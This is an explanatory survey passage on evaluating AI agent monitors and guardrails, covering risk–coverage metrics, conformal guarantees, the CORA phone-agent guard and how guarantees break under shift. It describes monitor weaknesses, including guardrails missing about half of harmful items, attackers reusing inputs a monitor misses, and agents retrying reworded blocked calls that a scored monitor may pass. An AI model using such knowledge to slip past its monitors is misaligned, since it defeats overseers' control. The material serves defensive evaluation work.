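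AURC also averages over operating points that nobody would use. Four-fifths of the weight falls on coverage below 80 percent, where the monitor would stop more than one action in five. Averaged only between 80 and 100 percent coverage, the harm rate is 0.49 percent for A and 1.66 percent for B.

When the curve measures verdict errors, AURC also doesn't show whether those errors are missed harmful items or false blocks. Llama Guard 3 and Aegis have similar values in Hu's comparison, 0.094 and 0.083, but Llama Guard 3 misses about twice as many harmful items, while Aegis makes many more false blocks.

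### Proposed replacements

One proposal, excess AURC, subtracts the ideal AURC from the monitor's. The result still depends on the base error rate, so *When should we trust the annotation?* also divides it by the difference between the random and ideal values. This relative AURC is 0 for an ideal order and 1 for a random one. It is 0.09 for A and 0.76 for B, and A's would rise only to 0.10 if a fifth of all actions were harmful.

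We shouldn't expect any real monitor to reach 0. Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap between a selective classifier and the ideal has several causes besides bad ranking: cases where the input doesn't determine the answer, a model too limited to use the information it has, small samples, and changes in the data. If A's scores are the true probabilities given all of the monitor's input, its 0.09 is the best possible. Rabanser and Papernot also find that rescaling scores without reordering them does little to close the gap. Improving the order requires a score that uses more information about each case.

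Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the weight that AURC puts on confident errors. Among 10,000 actions, a harmful one ranked first adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one ranked in the middle. A system can therefore improve both its accuracy and its ranking and still get a worse AURC. They found this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where a few very confident errors out of 446 gave the better system the worse score. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are harmful, so a monitor's AURC could depend heavily on a few doubtful labels.

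Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of errors that get through by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, and then averages over coverage. A harmful action in first place now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For harm among passed actions, their formula becomes

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × r × (1 − r) + r²/2

This gives 0.13 percent for A, 0.78 percent for B and 1 percent for random ordering. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of thirteen methods on five of six image datasets.

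Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC because they wanted to give heavy weight to confident errors, which no referral rule is likely to catch. In their data the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The choice between them matters less for a monitor that passes about 90 percent of actions, because a harmful action ranked first and one ranked in the middle both get through at any threshold the operator is likely to choose.

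Neither measure accounts for how bad each error is. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, using language models to judge which failures in a group of four would have the worst and the mildest consequences. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. At each coverage level, UtilityAUC keeps the answers with the highest scores and replaces the rest with refusals, then averages the total value over all levels. Four of the twenty models tested answered between 60 and 61 percent of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In the main test each model's score was only 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, so the differences come more from when the models refused than from any fine ranking. Weighting errors by their consequences also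 suits vetoing monitors, because missing 20 deletions of customer databases could do more damage than missing 140 spam emails.

A monitor that gives only verdicts has a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a system with a scored one by adjusting the scored system's threshold until both have the same coverage, then comparing their risks. This is like comparing monitors at equal block rates, except that it measures harm among passed actions instead of harm caught. For choosing a vetoing monitor, risk at two or three realistic coverage levels is more useful than any single figure for the area under the curve.

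### CorrectGuard and the guardrails that miss half the attacks

Operators often can't check a guardrail's verdicts, because privacy rules keep people from reading users' prompts and many commercial guardrails return no score. Faulkner and colleagues designed CorrectGuard for this situation. It uses a separate model to estimate, from the input and the guardrail's verdict, the probability that the verdict is correct. The operator can accept the verdicts with the highest estimates and send the others to a stronger system.

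The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used 13 public datasets with about 46,500 examples in total. These covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and ordinary prompts. They held out each dataset in turn and trained the correctness models on the other twelve, to imitate traffic unlike the training data. The three guardrails had these average error rates:

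| Guardrail | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% |

GPT-5.4, given ten worked examples, was the best judge of whether a verdict was correct. For Granite Guardian, it was right 84 percent of the time, whereas assuming that every verdict is correct would be right 58 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 returned no probabilities, so the risk–coverage curves come from smaller models: fine-tuned language models and simple neural networks that read a numerical summary of the text.

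Without ranking, a guardrail's AURC equals its error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the guardrails when all 13 datasets were pooled. The best correctness model for each guardrail reduced AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22. Part of that gain could come from telling easy datasets from hard ones, but the ranking also worked within datasets. With the fine-tuned Phi-4 model, verdicts in the top fifth of estimates were correct about 29 percentage points more often, on average, than those in the bottom fifth.

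At an observed risk of 15 percent, the best models kept 37.5 to 52 percent of the verdicts. An operator would have to send about half or more of the verdicts elsewhere and would still accept errors in 15 percent of the rest. At 10 percent risk, the models kept 23.8 to 36.1 percent. These risks were observed on the test data. A limit that holds for new data requires a certified bound, such as one from a conformal method. The correctness models' own probabilities can't be used as one because their expected calibration error was at least 20 percent.

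The area under a risk–coverage curve (AURC) can mislead. In one variant, designed to protect privacy, the correctness model received only a noisy string of bits derived from each text. The variant still reduced AURC by 18 to 35 percent, but at 10 percent risk it kept only 14.4 percent of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2 percent of those from the other two guardrails.

The three guardrails' error rates suggest that they lean toward passing items, contrary to the belief that such systems lean toward blocking. Each missed around half of the harmful items or more and blocked at most a tenth of the harmless ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion (c) is roughly 0.7 to 0.8, which means they block only when the evidence of harm is well above the neutral midpoint. Some of the misses may be outside the guardrails' intended scope, since a guard trained on harmful requests may not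 be meant to catch prompt injections. Of the four guards that Hu tested, two also lean toward passing and two are roughly balanced.

It is easy to see why an operator would hold this belief. Suppose Qwen3Guard had the same error rates on 10,000 actions, 200 of them harmful. It would block 794 actions, and 686 of those blocks, or 86 percent, would be false alarms. People would complain about the false alarms, while the 92 harmful actions it missed would mostly go unnoticed among the 9,206 it let through.

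## What does a conformal guarantee promise about a veto?

An error rate measured on one test set may not hold for the next actions a monitor checks. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits a future error rate, and the limit holds whether the monitor's scores are good or bad. The technique comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the labelled cases and the next case does not depend on their order. Developers now attach such guarantees to agent monitors, but the implications for caution depend on which error rate the guarantee limits.

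### Limiting the miss rate

To limit the share of harmful actions that get through, the operator needs n harmful actions that played no part in training. Split conformal calibration then works as follows:

1. Score the n harmful actions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable miss rate.
3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number, k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at or above it.

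With 199 harmful actions and an α of 5 percent, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

This works because exchangeability makes the next harmful action equally likely to take any rank among 200 scores, its own and the 199 in the sample. If no scores are tied, the monitor misses the new action only when it ranks among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is 10 in 200, or 5 percent. In general the chance is k / (n + 1), which is never more than α. Ties can only lower it, because the monitor blocks actions that score exactly at the threshold.

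*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that the proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Monitor C gives every action ten times the odds of harm that monitor A does, so it would get a higher threshold and make the same decisions as A. A conformal guarantee is therefore no evidence that a monitor's scores are accurate probabilities.

The method needs at least 19 harmful examples for a 5 percent limit and 99 for a 1 percent limit. With fewer examples, the monitor has to block everything to keep the guarantee. If only 2 percent of actions are harmful, finding 99 harmful ones means labelling about 5,000 actions, unless the operator collects or writes harmful examples separately.

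Because the sample contains only harmful actions, the limit doesn't depend on how common harm is. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes this point about label-conditional calibration, which calibrates on one class of cases at a time. But a monitor can meet a limit set for all harmful actions together and still fail on one kind. If a tenth of harmful actions are file deletions, a monitor that misses half the deletions and nothing else has an overall miss rate of 5 percent.

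The same paper addresses a related problem in tool calls by setting a separate threshold and risk budget for each role an argument can play, such as target, credential, command or content. A good record on message text then can't offset errors about who receives a payment. This requires a larger sample, since four kinds of harm with a 1 percent limit on each need at least 396 harmful examples.

### The luck of the calibration sample

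The 5 percent limit applies to the miss rate averaged over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one sample, which may lead to a higher or lower miss rate. If the actions are independent draws and no scores are tied, this miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 199 examples and a k of 10, it lies between about 2.4 and 8.4 percent in 95 percent of samples, and above 5 percent in 46 percent of them. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the average of this distribution, while its tail shows how often an operator draws a sample that leads to a high miss rate.

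The minimum of 19 calibration examples offers little protection, because the miss rate exceeds 10 percent for about one in seven calibration sets of that size. With 999 examples, the miss rate would usually be between 3.7 and 6.4 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes.

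An operator who wants confidence in the particular threshold can choose a lower one. With 199 examples, using the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth reduces the chance of exceeding the 5 percent limit from 46 percent to 6.4 percent. This method is the umbrella algorithm from Neyman–Pearson classification, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that such rules predate language-model monitoring. For 90 percent confidence, the minimum sample rises to 45 harmful examples for a 5 percent limit and 230 for a 1 percent limit.

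### Useless scores can meet the same limit

A monitor that scored actions at random could also guarantee a miss rate of 5 percent, by blocking about 95 percent of all actions, harmful or not. The table shows how this limit affects the 10,000 invented actions, assuming that ties break at random and the threshold gives a miss rate of exactly 5 percent.

| Scores | Harmful actions missed | Actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
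|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 10 of 200 | 2,000 | 18.5% |
| Monitor B | 10 of 200 | 9,333 | 93.3% |
| Random | 10 of 200 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

Monitor B gives its lowest score to 120 harmful actions, and the limit allows only 10 through. It can therefore pass only a twelfth of the actions with that score, or 667. All three rows have the same guarantee, but only A's scores do much to separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

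The miss rate is best compared with the share of all actions that pass. The two are equal when scores are random. Monitors A and B both pass 5 percent of harmful actions, but A passes 80 percent of all actions and B passes 6.7 percent. A developer who reports a guaranteed miss rate without the block rate omits the number that distinguishes these monitors.

Some published guarantees limit false blocks instead. Schirmer and colleagues set such a limit in their main experiments. One of these used Llama Guard's scores on conversations where testers tried to provoke harmful answers. False blocks stayed within the limit, but the catch rate levelled off below 80 percent. Another experiment tested monitors on solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-block rate near 30 percent, a dedicated verifier caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions, while a monitor using the answering model's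 own word probabilities caught about half. A guaranteed limit on false blocks, like a low false-block rate, is not evidence that a monitor is cautious.

### Three error rates with different denominators

Guarantees about harm can limit the miss rate, the share of all actions that are harmful and get through, or the share of passed actions that are harmful. The last of these is the selective risk from risk–coverage curves. The three numbers can look very different for the same monitor:

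| Error rate | Monitor A | Monitor B | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: harmful passed / all harmful | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Executed harm: harmful passed / all actions | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Harm among passed: harmful passed / all passed | 0.22% | 1.56% | 2% |

These figures are for the thresholds in use. If 2 percent of actions are harmful, a 5 percent limit on executed harm, or on harm among passed actions, would be met with no monitor at all. The same is true whenever the base rate of harmful actions is below the limit α. Executed harm equals the base rate times the miss rate, so an operator who wants a 5 percent miss rate at a 2 percent base rate has to limit executed harm to 0.1 percent.

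Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to limit executed harm. Their method works for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if a harmful action passes and 0 otherwise, and the n calibration actions include harmless ones. The operator chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful calibration actions passed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

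The added 1 counts the next action as a miss, whatever it turns out to be. If 20 of 999 calibration actions are harmful and the monitor passes every action, the result is 21/1,000, or 2.1 percent. That is below an α of 5 percent, so the method would have the monitor veto nothing.

The proof compares this threshold with one that nobody can compute in practice. Suppose the operator could add the next action and its label to the sample, then choose the highest threshold at which harmful passed actions make up at most α of the n + 1 actions. That threshold depends on all n + 1 actions in the same way, so the next action is no more likely than any other to be a harmful one that passes, and the chance that it is one is at most α. The real method counts the next action as a harmful one that passes, so its threshold is never higher than this one and it never lets more harm through.

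In one of the paper's tests, the method was set to keep the share of gut-polyp pixels that an image model missed to at most 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the model missed an average of 9.87 percent. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits often exceeded the limit.

### Certifying the harm rate among passed actions

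When the monitor becomes stricter, the harm rate among passed actions can rise as well as fall, as some risk–coverage curves show. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that its method can fail badly for losses that move in both directions, so this harm rate needs a different method.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator starts with the strictest threshold and calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful passed actions if the true rate were α. If that probability is at most δ, the threshold qualifies and the operator tests the next one, stopping at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that qualified keeps the harm rate at or below α.

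Suppose an operator wants 90 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the actions monitor A passes are harmful, and labels 1,000 random actions. If A passes only its lowest band, it passes 800 of these actions, one of them harmful. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, a sample of 800 would contain at most one harmful action 9.1 percent of the time. This is below the 10 percent limit that 90 percent confidence sets, so the threshold qualifies. If A also passes the next band, it passes 900 actions, two of them harmful. At the same true rate, a sample of 900 would contain at most two harmful actions 17.3 percent of the time, so this threshold fails and the search stops.

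The operator would have to block 20 percent of actions, although monitor A's existing threshold blocks only 10 percent and has a true harm rate of 0.22 percent. A larger sample would probably be enough to certify the existing threshold too. Even in monitor B's lowest band, 1.5 percent of actions are harmful, so no threshold is likely to qualify.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses similar bounds for models that answer questions or abstain. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. That result would be more informative to the operator of monitor B than a miss-rate guarantee with a 93 percent block rate. The proof assumes a list of K thresholds chosen in advance, each tested with an error allowance of δ/K. But the paper's algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration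 data and tests each with the full δ, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) that the error rate among answers given is more useful than the rate among all questions, because anyone can see whether the system answered. They give one bound on how often the model answers and another on how often those answers are correct. The correctness bound treats the share of correct answers in the calibration sample as the true share, so it leaves out some sampling error. Across six datasets, an average of 75 percent of their best method's answers were correct, so a model with a correctness guarantee can still be wrong in a quarter of the answers it gives.

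### How much a monitor has to block

A limit on harm among passed actions sometimes forces a monitor to block a certain share of actions, however good its scores are. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If μ is the base rate and is higher than α, the monitor must block at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all actions. To derive this, let v be the share of actions that pass. At most αv of all actions can be harmful and pass, and at most 1 − v can be harmful and blocked. These two amounts have to add up to at least μ, so v can be no larger than (1 − μ) / (1 − α).

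For the invented actions, limiting harmful actions to 0.5 percent of those passed requires blocking at least 1.5 percent of all actions. Monitor A would have to block about 7.4 percent, because it scores some harmless actions above some harmful ones. Monitor B would have to block everything. So would a monitor with random scores, because 2 percent of the actions it passed would still be harmful however many it blocked.

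Kotte's main examples are language models that extract information or answer questions. On one name-tagging task, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24 percent. To meet a 10 percent error target, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6 percent of inputs. A smaller model with an error rate of 42 percent would have to abstain on at least 35.6 percent. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and strict error target, and the most successful of three methods certified 80 of them.

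The same arithmetic can make a monitor look strict on a test set full of attacks. If half the test cases are harmful and the limit on harm among passed cases is 5 percent, the monitor must block at least 47 percent of all cases. A high block rate on such a test set reflects the mix of cases as well as the monitor.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies systems that stay within their limits by doing nothing. The systems sort security alerts by type of attack, or leave them to an analyst. The guarantee limits the share of all alerts that the system labels wrongly. In one training run, a baseline met the limit without labelling a single alert, although this did not happen again when Li retrained it. The problem comes from the rate itself:

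wrong decisions / all cases = action rate × error rate among decisions made

A system that rarely acts can therefore make few errors across all cases even when a large share of its decisions are wrong. Li proposes guaranteeing a minimum action rate as well. If at most 5 percent of all cases end in a wrong decision and the system acts on at least 80 percent, then at most 6.25 percent of its decisions are wrong. It also decides correctly in at least 75 percent of all cases.

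An operator can estimate the action rate from logs without labels. If the threshold was already fixed and the monitor passed 900 of 1,000 new actions, Li's formula gives 90 percent confidence that it passes at least 86.6 percent. In Li's experiments, six language models sorted alerts from three datasets under four error limits. In 65 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and limit, errors stayed within the limit on all five random splits. At the 5 percent limit, the systems labelled an average of 83.4 percent of alerts correctly without help.

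A minimum action rate prevents a vetoing monitor from blocking everything, but not from passing everything. If harmful actions are rare enough, a monitor that passes everything can also meet a limit on executed harm. Combining a minimum action rate with a limit on the miss rate rules out both extremes. A monitor that passes at least 80 percent of all actions but at most 5 percent of harmful ones must be telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

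### The unit and the labels

As the exploding-bandit test showed, a limit per action can be too loose for an agent that takes many actions. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to whole episodes instead. Its method keeps a running total of the harm an agent has done and calibrates when to stop the agent, so the guarantee covers the expected harm in an episode. The calibration sample must therefore consist of episodes, so 1,000 actions from ten episodes count as ten examples.

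One version of the method gives the scorer less to read by showing it only the records that link private data to outgoing actions. At intermediate risk limits, this roughly halved the number of records, and agents completed more tasks than when the scorer read everything. Randomly chosen records of the same total size brought similar gains, so the benefit may come from reading less rather than from choosing the right records.

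Guarantees also depend on how the calibration labels define an error. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that turn questions into database queries and abstain when confidence is low. The usual label marks a query as correct if it returns the expected result on one sample database, which a wrong query can do by chance. The researchers calibrated two models to return wrong answers to at most 10 percent of questions. Two database experts who didn't know the original labels put the actual rates at 20.0 and 17.2 percent.

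A stricter test with several databases rejected many answers that the experts accepted. Reviewers also disagree about which agent actions are harmful, so if a lenient reviewer labels the calibration sample, the guarantee covers only the actions that reviewer considers harmful.

### CORA's guarantee for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, using the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. About half of its training examples were harmful, and the training loss gave those examples extra weight. Both choices tend to inflate scores, as they did for monitor C, but conformal calibration can correct for that by raising the threshold.

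CORA runs an action if its score is at or below τ, the highest value for which

(harmful calibration actions scored at or below τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the score is higher, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends aborting, asking the user or reconsidering. According to the paper, an α of 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That describes the share of passed actions that are harmful, but the formula limits the share of all actions that are both passed and harmful, which is smaller whenever the system blocks anything.

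The team also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks. The harmful tasks involve 29 apps and are split equally between malicious requests, instructions planted on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. A language model judged whether each step was harmful. The results on the harmful tasks for CORA and for AutoGLM, the agent it guards, were:

| System | Executed harm | Harm among executed steps | Steps executed |
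|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

The paper's component tests use a limit of 5 percent. The unguarded agent already met that limit, with less executed harm than CORA. CORA had a lower harm rate among the steps it executed, but that rate, 5.34 percent, was above the limit the paper's description would imply. The table's last column appears in the paper as a "goal achievement rate", but an appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, and an agent can execute many steps without completing its task.

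Small differences in these figures deserve little weight. For GPT-5, the paper reports executed harm of 0.40 percent and harm among executed steps of 0.34 percent, which can't both be correct under its own definitions. The benchmark tasks also came from a different source than the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

When the researchers added the benign tasks, CORA's executed harm fell from 4.37 to 2.19 percent. Its handling of the harmful tasks hadn't changed, but half the weight was now on tasks where no harm was possible.

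The evidence on interruptions is more favourable. CORA called the Diagnostician on 19.23 percent of steps in harmful tasks and 0.42 percent in benign ones. The paper labels this an "over-intervention rate", but the figure for harmful tasks includes justified interventions. Every intervention in a benign task is a false alarm, so the 0.42 percent figure means false alarms were very rare in those tasks.

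In one component test on 1,075 held-out actions, CORA ran 89.95 percent of the actions at a calibrated threshold of 0.952, and executed harm was 2.42 percent. In another with the same threshold and sample size, it ran 93.30 percent, and executed harm was 5.67 percent. The guarantee holds only on average, so one result slightly over 5 percent doesn't refute it.

The difference may be because the other test also counted actions that the Guardian rejected and the Diagnostician then allowed. If both tests used the same actions, these additional actions made up 3.35 percent of the total, and nearly all were harmful. The conformal guarantee applies only to the Guardian's threshold, so an operator would need to calibrate the whole system to cover such releases.

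MobileRisk, a public benchmark of phone-agent behaviour, makes it possible to separate CORA's ability to recognise harm from its willingness to block. The published rates imply that about half the cases were harmful for both systems in this table:

| System | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases blocked | d′ | c | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 44.1% | 26.5% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 51.7% |
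| CORA | 76.5% | 53.9% | 0.62 | −0.41 | 66.4% |
| Block everything | 100% | 100% | n/a | n/a | 66.7% |

CORA caught many more harmful cases, mostly because it blocked more readily. Its criterion (c) moved from 0.39 to −0.41, while its discrimination (d′) rose only from 0.48 to 0.62, below monitor B's 0.8. It still missed almost a quarter of the harmful cases and blocked more than half of the harmless ones.

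Feng, Du and colleagues report that CORA had the highest F1 of the methods they compared. But the rates for one other method, a vision-language model acting as critic, imply that only about 5 percent of the cases it was tested on were harmful, which makes a high F1 much harder to reach. On CORA's own mix of cases, blocking everything would have given a slightly higher F1 than CORA's.

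## When does a conformal guarantee stop holding?

A conformal guarantee can fail even when the mathematics is right, because the proof depends on assumptions about where the calibration examples came from, who labelled them and how the operator chose the threshold. CORA's calibration data, for example, came from a different source than its benchmark tasks.

### Deployment that differs from calibration

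Suppose a monitor misses 32 percent of the harmful actions that look routine and 2 percent of those that look dangerous. If a tenth of the harmful actions in the calibration sample look routine, the miss rate in that sample is 5 percent. If half of them look routine in deployment, the miss rate rises to 17 percent, even though the monitor and its threshold haven't changed.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* bounds how far the expected loss can exceed α. The excess is at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the example that distance is 0.4, so the upper bound on the expected loss is 45 percent, which is valid but not very useful. Recalibrating on labelled examples from deployment removes the distance term from the bound.

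Weighted calibration is an alternative that needs no new labels. Each calibration example gets a weight, equal to how many times as common such actions are in deployment as in calibration. Here a routine-looking action has a weight of 5 and a dangerous-looking one has a weight of about 0.56. The operator then chooses the highest threshold for which

(weights of missed calibration actions + weight of the new action) / (sum of all these weights, missed or not) ≤ α

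With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Tibshirani and colleagues proved the theorem behind the method in 2019, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it. The theorem requires that an identical input is as likely to be harmful as before, which is called covariate shift. It also requires exact weights, and calibration data that could include every kind of input found in deployment, because no weight can make up for a kind of attack that the calibration data could never contain.

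Operators rarely know the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can estimate them reliably for inputs as complex as prompts, and that very uneven weights can make the result valid but uninformative. A vetoing monitor would then block too many actions. For example, with 199 calibration examples of weight 1 and a 5 percent limit, the monitor has to block any action with a weight of 11 or more, whatever its score.

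*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) caps the weights while learning them, then aims for a slightly stricter target to offset the resulting error. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves bounds on the actual risk that depend on how wrong the estimated weights are.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests weighted calibration on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small fine-tuned classifiers. Each classifier produced a set of labels that should contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the sets contained it 17.5 percent of the time for Llama Guard 3 and 19 percent for ShieldGemma. Weighting raised these figures by 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively.

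Leong estimated the weights by training another model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the old and new prompts perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and the weighting corrected nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed this on a collection of real jailbreaks, where coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard 3 and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma.

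The initial drop in coverage is harder to interpret because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Calibrating on harmless prompts guarantees nothing about coverage on harmful ones, even if their wording stays the same.

Leong also tested an alarm that compares the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one and so needs no labels. In 86.8 percent of test runs, it went off after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. Such an alarm wouldn't help monitor B much, because B's scores would look the same as before if the harmful actions it scores at 0.001 became more common.

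An operator who keeps receiving labels can also adjust the threshold continuously. Kotte found that under gradual change, a fixed threshold missed its target in 60 percent of configurations and an adaptive one in 4 percent. When the data came from a different dataset with an error rate above the target, both failed on 14 of 16 transfers. As printed, however, the adaptive rule accepts more cases after an error, when it should accept fewer. If the experiments used that version, their results are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general.

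*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proposes a rule whose risk bound holds at every point in a stream of cases. Conformal risk control exceeded its 5 percent limit in all ten runs under two kinds of shift in mathematics problems, with error rates of 5.4 and 14.6 percent. The proposed rule stayed within its limit in every run. The size of the overrun matters as well as the number of failed runs, since 5.4 percent is only slightly over the limit.

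### Steps, retries and feedback

Exchangeability is hard to justify for agents even if the tasks stay the same, because each action depends on earlier events in the run. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops, and model updates change the outputs.

A per-step limit can understate the risk over a whole run, by an amount that depends on how often the monitor's misses coincide. Suppose an attack takes five harmful actions and the monitor misses each one 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 5 percent if the misses always happen together, 23 percent if they are independent and 25 percent if they never coincide. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, describes the standard fix of dividing the risk budget among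 the steps. In this example, each step would get 1 percent, and the minimum number of harmful calibration examples would rise from 19 to 99.

Dependence between misses makes it less likely that at least one action gets through, but it makes an attack more likely to succeed when the monitor has several chances to stop it. If all five actions in the attack above must get through, the attack succeeds about 3 times in 10 million when the misses are independent and 5 percent of the time when they always happen together. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Li found an average correlation of 0.30 between the errors of two stages in a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack, apparently because some cases are hard for both.

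Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors were also linked across steps in runs of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. A tester should therefore check a monitor's scores separately for early and late actions.

Blocking an action changes what the agent does next. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents retried blocked calls under a guard that checks each tool call against fixed rules. When the guard gave no reason for a denial, agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions. The share of cases in which they met the missing requirement and completed the action also rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent.

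A fixed rule returns the same result for the same call in the same situation, but a scored monitor may give a reworded call a lower score. If a harmful action has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is about 14 percent. A calibration sample of first attempts contains none of these reworded calls.

Retries can also raise the block rate when nothing dangerous is happening. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a control system that treats a repeated action as a repeated mistake. After a temporary fault, it blocks the retry that would have fixed the problem, and the agent can use up its remaining steps on blocked proposals. The paper calls this a "block storm" and proposes letting some retries through. Letting them through would be a poor remedy if the monitor had blocked the action because it was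 harmful.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) deals with thresholds that change the data they are applied to. The operator moves the threshold in stages, collects new data after each move, and leaves a margin for sampling error and for the change that the next threshold will cause. For an agent monitor, this means calibrating on runs in which the monitor was already blocking actions.

A more exact repair is possible when the change comes from the system itself. If an operator replaces one version of an agent with another, the operator can compute how likely each version is to take a given action and use the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe version to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The method assumes that the environment stays the same.

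Simple ratios are no longer enough when an agent is updated repeatedly on its own results. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that these ratios correct for the difference between versions but ignore how each version depends on data from earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory handle any form of dependence, but the general version requires far too much computation to be practical.

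### Inputs chosen to get through

A miss-rate guarantee is an average over cases from a fixed source. Someone who wants a harmful action to pass will look for cases the monitor misses, and if they find one that works, they can use it every time. The 5 percent guarantee then does not limit how often they succeed.

Weights can't fix this because they compare two distributions, and an attacker can change the input after the defender has estimated the weights. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls this "a worst-case problem, not a reweighting one".

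One response is to add limits that don't depend on how common an input is. Sankar and colleagues' guard never runs a call that its rules forbid, if every call passes through it and its information about the environment is correct. On a benchmark of attacks, it reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the rules only let agents read data, so success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom tasks, which rarely require changing anything, success hardly fell. The guard also can't stop harmful text in an answer, and its rules may be incomplete.

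### Labels that depend on the judge

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu and colleagues report that experts found up to twice as many wrong database queries as the guarantee allowed. They also relabelled the answers of four models with a stricter test, which uses several databases instead of one. The measured risk rose by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, even though the system hadn't changed.

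The stricter test also made errors. The experts found that only about 36 percent of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15 to 18 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. Many of the other rejections came from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries. An operator who switches to a stricter judge may therefore get a more restrictive monitor without getting a correct guarantee.

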